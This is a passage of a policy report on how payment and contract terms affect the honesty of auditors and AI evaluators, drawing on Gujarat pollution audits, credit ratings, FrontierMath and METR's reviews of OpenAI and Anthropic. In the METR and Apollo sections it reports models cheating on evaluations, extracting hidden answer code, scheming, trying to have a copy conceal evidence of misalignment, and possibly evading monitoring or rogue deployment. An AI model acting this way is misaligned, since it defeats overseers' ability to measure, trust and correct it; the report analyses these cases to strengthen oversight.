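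Public cases are an unrepresentative sample. Journalists rarely write about a contract that worked, so failures are likely to be overrepresented, but the worst failures may never become public. Steele and colleagues could obtain Coca-Cola's agreements because public universities have to answer records requests, which private AI evaluators generally don't have to do. Dong's results reached the public only after newspapers covered her story, and a researcher who quietly obeyed a similar clause would not appear in any list of cases.

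## What does paid testing and inspection show about who chooses and pays?

Inspectors report more honestly when the company they inspect no longer chooses or pays them and someone repeats a sample of their measurements. The best evidence is a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Some of the changes would also be hard to copy in AI evaluation, where evaluators are few, developers can often decline to take part, and nobody knows the correct result.

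### Gujarat's old system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. This is a client-pays model, in which an organisation chooses and pays whoever checks it.

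The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years. The same auditor could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row. If the regulator found a report inaccurate, it could strike off the auditor and void the auditor's reports on other plants. An AI evaluator that softened a report would face no comparable official penalty.

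These safeguards did little good. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). During the experiment, plants that still hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

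The researchers checked the auditors' reports by paying engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at the same plants. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were above the legal limit, while these back-checks found that 59 percent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

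### What the reform changed

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system for two years. The other 240 stayed under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report concluded. The engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings. The auditors knew the chance of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

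The money in the pool was raised for the study and did not come from the plants. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when an outsider pays, but not whether an industry would tolerate a levy to fund its own auditors.

The table shows the share of particle readings that fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
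|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The results for all pollutants together were similar. Under the old system, about 56 of every 100 readings were within the limit according to the back-checks, but auditors reported about 85. Under the reform, about 62 were within the limit and auditors reported about 67. The overstatement fell from 29 readings per 100 to about 5, which is the 80 percent reduction.

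The back-checked plants in the old system were not a random sample, because the researchers favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the reform. But the full set of audit reports, which doesn't have this problem, supports the same conclusion. Auditors reported 83 percent of readings as compliant under the old system and about 15 percentage points fewer under the reform.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the old system, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. This should worry anyone who relies on an AI evaluator's reputation, since a firm that did honest work for one client didn't necessarily do so for another.

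About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For organic pollution in wastewater, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a limit of 30. The fall came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate also depended partly on a few very high readings under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme values.

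The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was just above the limit. Similarly, an honest AI evaluation might do little to make a model safer unless someone is prepared to act on a bad result.

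### Why the parts can't be separated

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms together, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The reforms also depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some back-checks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

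There are two hints about the separate effects. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the researchers began paying for accuracy, with no such jump in the old system. This suggests the bonus helped, if nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately under the old system if the colleges had recently back-checked one of their plants, though Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative.

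Both hints concern checking and rewarding accuracy. Neither isolates the effect of who chose or paid the auditor, so we can't estimate from the experiment how much it would help if AI developers merely stopped paying their evaluators. The experiment is much better evidence for combining that change with random assignment and back-checks.

Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries, and that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

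### When Standard & Poor's started charging issuers

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while different groups paid them.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't easily explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

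The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. In a 2011 summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues estimated that this cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had lower credit quality, whose issuers had the most to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply become more optimistic, its other ratings should have risen too.

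The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because S&P chose when to switch. It also doesn't show that the ratings became less accurate when they rose, since S&P could have been too harsh while investors were paying. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary experimental evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise it. An AI evaluator funded by people worried about AI could similarly lean towards alarm, so changing who pays may change the direction of the bias without removing it.

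The bond market resembles AI evaluation more closely than Gujarat's audit market does in one way, because it had a few prominent agencies with reputations to protect. S&P's ratings still rose, though modestly. Duflo and colleagues think reputation should work better in markets like this, but that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight.

### More testers, more passes

Competition can make a client-pays model worse. In New York State, drivers take their cars to licensed private stations for emissions tests, and most of these stations also sell repairs or other services. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars.

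*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car would pass by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so for each additional station, about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed. The estimate rose to 0.09 points when the researchers accounted for each car's mileage, age, make and model and for the neighbourhood.

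Stations might simply cluster in places where people look after their cars. To test this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company. These stations have no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when more stations were nearby. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and it increased leniency more at new stations than at established ones.

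A station's fee did not depend on the result, which is also OpenAI's rule for its evaluators. But stations still had a reason to pass cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth far more than the test. The leniency persisted even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

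This complicates AI policy because almost everyone wants more evaluators. Brundage and colleagues, for example, recommend rapidly expanding the supply of auditors without compromising quality. More evaluators would add expertise and shorten waits, but developers would also have more chances to find a lenient one. A new evaluator with no other clients might be the most eager to please.

The comparison is imperfect because a driver with a failing car usually just wants the certificate, while an AI developer often wants to know about a dangerous flaw before criminals or journalists find it. Developers should therefore be better clients than drivers, at least until a bad result threatens a release date.

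### Invented data and the laboratory rules

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, ran 35 to 40 percent of the toxicology tests done by private American laboratories. Its largest customer was the chemical company Monsanto, which hired it in 1969 to run two-year rat studies of PCBs, chemicals used in paints and electrical equipment. A laboratory assistant later testified that wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged animals, and that his manager made up body weights to fill gaps in the records.

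In 1975 the laboratory sent Monsanto a draft that described one PCB as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and the laboratory agreed. In 1983 a court convicted three men of fraud in a case that centred on a different Monsanto chemical. One of them had worked for Monsanto before and after his time at the laboratory.

A non-interference clause would have forbidden the request to change the wording, but it's hard to see who would have enforced it. Monsanto got the sentence it wanted and the laboratory kept its largest customer, so neither had a reason to complain. The clause also wouldn't have covered the invented weights unless Monsanto had asked for them.

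The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose a different remedy, a set of rules called Good Laboratory Practice. It proposed the rules in 1976 and made them final in 1978, according to Peterson's *FDA GLP Regulations*, so it acted before the convictions. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training page on the history of the rules, reports that a wider FDA survey had found similar problems at other companies. The rules were still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

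The rules in FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) are mainly meant to ensure that a study can be reconstructed. Laboratories must keep the raw data, usually for at least two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after the company submits the results, whichever is shorter. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and date and sign the change. For studies longer than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep a sample of each batch of the substance it tested.

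Each laboratory needs a quality assurance unit whose staff have no part in the study they check. The unit inspects the work during the study, compares the final report with the raw data, and signs a statement that appears in the report. FDA inspectors can visit the laboratory and copy most of its records, though not the unit's own notes on the problems it found. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA won't consider the study. The FDA can also disqualify a laboratory for serious violations, and may then presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable. If it does, the company that relied on those studies has to show that they are sound.

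The sponsor still chooses and pays the laboratory, and the study plan must record the date the sponsor approved it. Good Laboratory Practice makes it harder to invent data or hide a change, but it does little to stop a company from choosing an easy question. There seems to be no evidence on its effects as good as that from Gujarat, so nobody can say how much bias it removed.

### What a promise would have changed

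A non-interference clause would have made little difference in most of these cases, because the client rarely had to interfere. A New York driver doesn't have to ask for a lenient test, and a bond issuer didn't have to call an S&P analyst. In Gujarat, some plants may have agreed on the result with their auditors in advance, which a clause would forbid. But the penalties for false reports were already severe and hadn't prevented them.

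Under the successful reform in Gujarat, a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report, and there was a one in five chance that a college would repeat any reading an auditor had invented. Neither measure depended on anybody's promise. A non-interference clause could still be useful alongside measures like these, since it would give an evaluator grounds to refuse a request like Monsanto's.

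### Could AI evaluation copy these remedies?

Random assignment needs several evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms certified to audit this class of plant in the first year of the experiment. People from some 68 contract laboratories came to hear about the FDA's new rules, according to its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979). The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, but their specialties differ, so a biosecurity group like SecureBio can't easily take over Apollo's work on deception.

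Even so, a draw between just two qualified evaluators would help, because the developer couldn't pick the more lenient one. The assignment could also last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated work such as financial auditing, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books.

A bigger obstacle is that an AI developer could usually refuse an assigned evaluator it disliked and rely on its own tests instead. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, about 30 percent of the plants filed no report in a given year. Random assignment would probably have to be required by law, or at least backed by a joint commitment that several developers would be embarrassed to abandon.

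A central pool is easier to imagine, and proposals for pooled funding of AI evaluations would copy this part of the reform. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. But the pool in Gujarat replaced nearly everything an auditor needed from a plant except access to the site, which the regulator could require. Even with a generous grant, an AI evaluator would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

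Back-checks are the hardest part to copy. A college could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later and get a reading close to the truth, but AI evaluators have no such instrument. If two teams test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with the same small computing budget, both will probably underestimate it. Under Gujarat's bonus scheme, both would be paid for accuracy because their results agreed.

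A back-check could still catch some mistakes. If the second team gets the model to complete an attack that the first team reported it couldn't, the first team underestimated the model, and that is clear even without knowing the model's true limit. If the second team also fails, readers learn much less. Back-checks of AI evaluations would therefore be better at exposing a missed danger than at confirming that a model is safe, so it would make more sense to give the second team a larger budget than to have it repeat the first test exactly.

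The second team would also need the same model that the first evaluator used. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. Good Laboratory Practice requires laboratories to keep samples of what they tested, and a developer could likewise keep a copy of the exact version evaluated. But outsiders would have to trust that the copy was the same version. Brundage and colleagues think audits that could rule out serious deception by a developer are not yet technically feasible.

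Record-keeping would be the easiest remedy to adopt, because it works even with very few evaluators. AI evaluations already produce written transcripts, which are easier to store and review than laboratory animals. An evaluator could keep every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and have someone outside the project compare the report with the records. That would make it much harder to drop bad runs or soften a result undetected.

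However, good records don't make up for a weak test, and someone with the power to act on them needs to read them. The FDA can refuse to consider a study if the laboratory won't open its files, but no official has comparable power over most AI evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Without such a body, confidentiality terms could leave the developer as the only party outside the evaluator able to inspect its records.

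## What happened when AI evaluators reported on developers they depend on?

Evaluators have published sharp criticism of developers whose permission they needed, so they can keep some independence even when a developer can block their report. But METR, which publishes unusually detailed notes on the terms of its evaluations, has criticised developers' evidence while agreeing that their models posed little catastrophic risk. Outsiders don't know what a developer would do with a report that rejected that conclusion. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims in a project where the developers had no right to approve its report.

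### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced its new model o3, which scored just over 25 percent on the test, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The first four versions of the paper had not mentioned OpenAI, as one of Epoch AI's contractors pointed out in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint on the forum LessWrong.

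Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing. OpenAI's competitors did not have this access, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI could still test any company's models and publish the results.

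Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the contract had also barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's access to the data. Even the December acknowledgement left out that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

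Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. Epoch AI could have told them that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them, and it didn't name OpenAI. The contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to email about the problems, in case they leaked. OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the problems, already had a copy.

OpenAI agreed not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing, and a contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it. A developer could also benefit without training on the problems. Suppose it tried 20 versions of a model, each with a 20 percent chance of solving any given problem, and announced only the best score. On 300 problems, luck alone would raise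 that score to about 24 percent. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate, but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it completed its own test.

That test needed the holdout set. Besiroglu described the set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but the lead mathematician wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it, so OpenAI had announced its score before the independent check was ready. Epoch AI later explained that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. A model that can really solve 25 percent of such problems would usually score between about 13 and 37 percent on 50 of them, so the holdout set could expose only a large exaggeration.

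Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. A colleague took this to mean that better terms had been achievable. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. By then, OpenAI had commissioned a further set of harder problems. A reader asked whether AI companies would get access to Epoch AI's next benchmark, on computer use. The colleague guessed that it would stay private but declined to promise this.

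There is no evidence that OpenAI altered a problem or a result. Epoch AI received technical expertise as well as money from OpenAI, so a claim that OpenAI had no role in the design would have been doubtful. But even if OpenAI had strictly observed a non-interference clause, readers would not have learned from it who had paid or who had the answers.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

METR takes no money from developers, but it still needed OpenAI's approval for its reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026). According to a note in each report, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement. This condition came with the access, so METR could not avoid it by refusing OpenAI's money.

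In a footnote to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR describes how the approval worked. METR had "an informal understanding" that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and not approving conclusions about safety. It changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. But METR adds that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

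Those conclusions could include a report's most important ones. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low risk partly because of assurances from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR did not independently verify these statements.

METR's forecast in the same report also depended partly on confidential information. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks the model completes with 50% success, based on how long they take skilled humans. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. The worst case assumed that OpenAI might have had similarly capable models in-house 60 days before it released them. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information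 about this, and METR settled on a cautious upper limit of 20 hours. Readers don't know what OpenAI disclosed, so they can't check how cautious the limit was.

METR also had little time, and a right to publish freely would not have given it more. It first got access to a version of the model on November 4. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

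For GPT-5, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from the report in reply to a reader on LessWrong:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for OpenAI about the model
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The first item still matters because, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist had made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Readers therefore lost some of the detail they needed to judge whether this added confidence was justified.

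The GPT-5.6 Sol report shows that OpenAI would approve unflattering findings. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

The cheating made the model's abilities very hard to measure. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. Some of those scores were probably not public, so OpenAI might have been able to block that conclusion.

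METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and reported it, because if OpenAI could detect these incidents, it would probably notice more serious misalignment too. This argument is reasonable, but METR acknowledges that future models might get better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and that an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's unredacted reports

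METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions of their own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic let METR read the full report and asked it to comment publicly on the planned redactions.

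METR found that the redactions were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked them all, and that its stated reasons justified them. Most hid technical details that might help competitors. Ordinary readers can't judge this for themselves because they can't see what was redacted.

METR's questions also exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A developer can answer honestly and still be wrong about its own model, which is a reason to be cautious about the assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify.

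METR's checks had limits here too. It got permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, and the published version listed 12. The number fell partly because Anthropic had improved the report by addressing many of METR's criticisms. Readers could see only the remaining weaknesses and a footnote giving the earlier total.

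In 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original version and one of a later revision, which made changes to the report easier to see. METR advised readers to rely on the first review. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. Its confidence was based partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an evaluator required to report before release would not have had.

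METR was harsher in May 2026, when it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, and agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

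In the harshest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also wrote that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

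This is good evidence that METR can criticise a developer on the basis of private information, even though Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal risk report, because METR began it before Anthropic announced employee-like access for evaluators.

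### When the conclusion is public but the evidence is not

With greater access, METR also saw more evidence it was not allowed to publish. In November 2026 it released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

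That is a legitimate concern, since the assessment was about how to develop AI faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where an independent expert might disagree.

Private access still gave readers information that was not in Anthropic's own report. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2 and that the company considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

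Anthropic's public statement might have been accurate, but its wording made the result sound more reassuring than the private estimate did. In a companion review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without the private report, outsiders would have had much less reason to question how close Anthropic was to that threshold.

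### Self-restraint in the Frontier Risk Report

METR had more editorial freedom in a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, the four companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored those models. METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

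No company had a right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but acknowledged that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR disclosing its departure. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval.

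If six developers had joined and the two with the worst results had left after reading their private reports, METR could have published a report on the remaining four without mentioning the other two. There is no evidence that any company left, but METR's terms would have kept readers from finding out if one had.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR told readers about redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not tell them about the redaction of some interesting supporting details.

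The companies' influence went beyond redactions. METR wrote that it depends on "strong working relationships" with developers, and that this affected the pilot's design and judgement calls. It was fairly slow to contest redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

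Leaving out a weak claim can be good editing, but leaving out comparisons between developers is harder to justify, because readers might reasonably want to know which one had the worst safeguards. A non-interference clause would not have prevented these choices, since METR made them itself. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing choices that few readers could have discovered. But the choices are direct evidence that dependence on access can affect a report even if the developer has no power to approve it.

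The table compares the developers' powers over METR's reports with what METR disclosed about their use.

| Subject of METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI models, August 2025 to June 2026 | Refuse approval of the text | No changes to conclusions or tone; three kinds of material removed from the GPT-5 report |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review METR's text before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
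| Internal AI use at four developers, May 2026 | Leave silently or redact non-public information | Only redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after comments |
| Research speed-up at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |

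### Bad news from a paid evaluator

Apollo Research generally charges market rates, so its record is a better test of how an evaluator behaves when the developer is also a paying customer, which METR's record can't show. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it publicly or inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card.

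It isn't certain that Anthropic paid for this test, but Apollo was evidently willing to give very bad news to a developer whose future business it might want. Anthropic was also willing to publish it. This counts against the idea that commercial evaluators can only reassure their clients.

However, this finding was unusually easy to publish. It concerned a version that Anthropic did not release, and Anthropic could explain in the same document that it had since largely fixed the underlying problem. The same advice about the final version would have put much more pressure on both sides, because Anthropic would have had to either delay the release or ignore its evaluator.

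Confidentiality also affected what other evaluators could learn from the test. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report a few months later, it needed permission to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen.

### Would a worse report have come out?

OpenAI and Anthropic let a lot of criticism through, which is some evidence that they were not using their powers to suppress it. Anthropic could have vetoed the October 2026 review but did not remove a word. METR's statements that it never changed a conclusion are stronger evidence. A developer could block a report without METR having to lie, but if OpenAI had forced METR to soften a finding, METR's published notes would be false, and METR would have risked its reputation by writing them.

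But every review of Anthropic described above supported the company's main conclusion that catastrophic risk was low, and METR's reports on the three OpenAI models were broadly reassuring too. A developer loses little by allowing criticism of its survey methods in a report that agrees with it on the main point. It would lose far more if an evaluator wrote that a model was too dangerous to release.

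Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports on a developer's models, and each has a 10 percent chance of reaching an alarming conclusion. If the developer blocks nothing, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten are reassuring. If it blocks every alarming report, all the published ones will be reassuring. Ten reassuring reports should therefore make a reader somewhat more suspicious, but they are far from proof of suppression. If readers knew how many reports the evaluator had started, they could at least see whether any were missing.

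Comparing METR's evaluations done with developers to those that needed no developer's permission isn't a good test of its independence. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. Those models were less capable than the best American ones, so METR would have had less reason for alarm about them regardless of who controlled its access.

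Some critics think these evaluations do more for the developer than for the public. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. In his view, presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

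Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. METR can criticise the company but can't make it delay a release or keep providing the access needed to investigate further. His claim about Anthropic's motives is much more speculative, and he wrote in September 2026, before METR published its harshest review of the company. The social ties remain, but that review is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR exists to make Anthropic look good.

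A reader who commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report also argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true of any single project, though in the long run developers need credible evaluators too.

Even complete independence would not solve the technical problem of measuring risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature. She points out that developers don't make standard claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model can also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests.

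METR ran into a related problem in June 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR (2026) could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities, and no contract term could have made those tasks harder. METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

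METR wrote that readers should not treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight", given that OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions. It considers such evaluations useful practice for a more formal system. A developer that cites one as proof that its model is safe is claiming more for the evaluation than METR does.

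## Which contract terms would protect an AI evaluation?

An evaluator most needs the right to publish without the developer's approval and enough access to run a proper test. These two terms have better evidence than the other six below, though nobody has compared AI evaluations with and without any of these terms. None of the eight lets an evaluator stop a launch. The terms also depend on each other, because a developer that can't block a report may still be able to cut the test short.

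### Publication and redaction

An evaluator should be free to publish once a fixed review period ends, whether or not the developer has replied. Five working days is probably enough for a developer to check a report on its own model. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, the company can refuse to approve publication or never reply. Oostrom's study of psychiatric drug trials is good evidence that selective publication causes bias. No study shows that a deadline prevents this bias, but a deadline would clearly have helped Betty Dong publish her thyroid drug study sooner.

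A developer could evade the deadline by sending comments on the fifth day and insisting that the revised report needs a new review, so the contract should allow only one review period. That period should end no later than the model's launch. Otherwise, the developer could release the model before the evaluator is free to speak.

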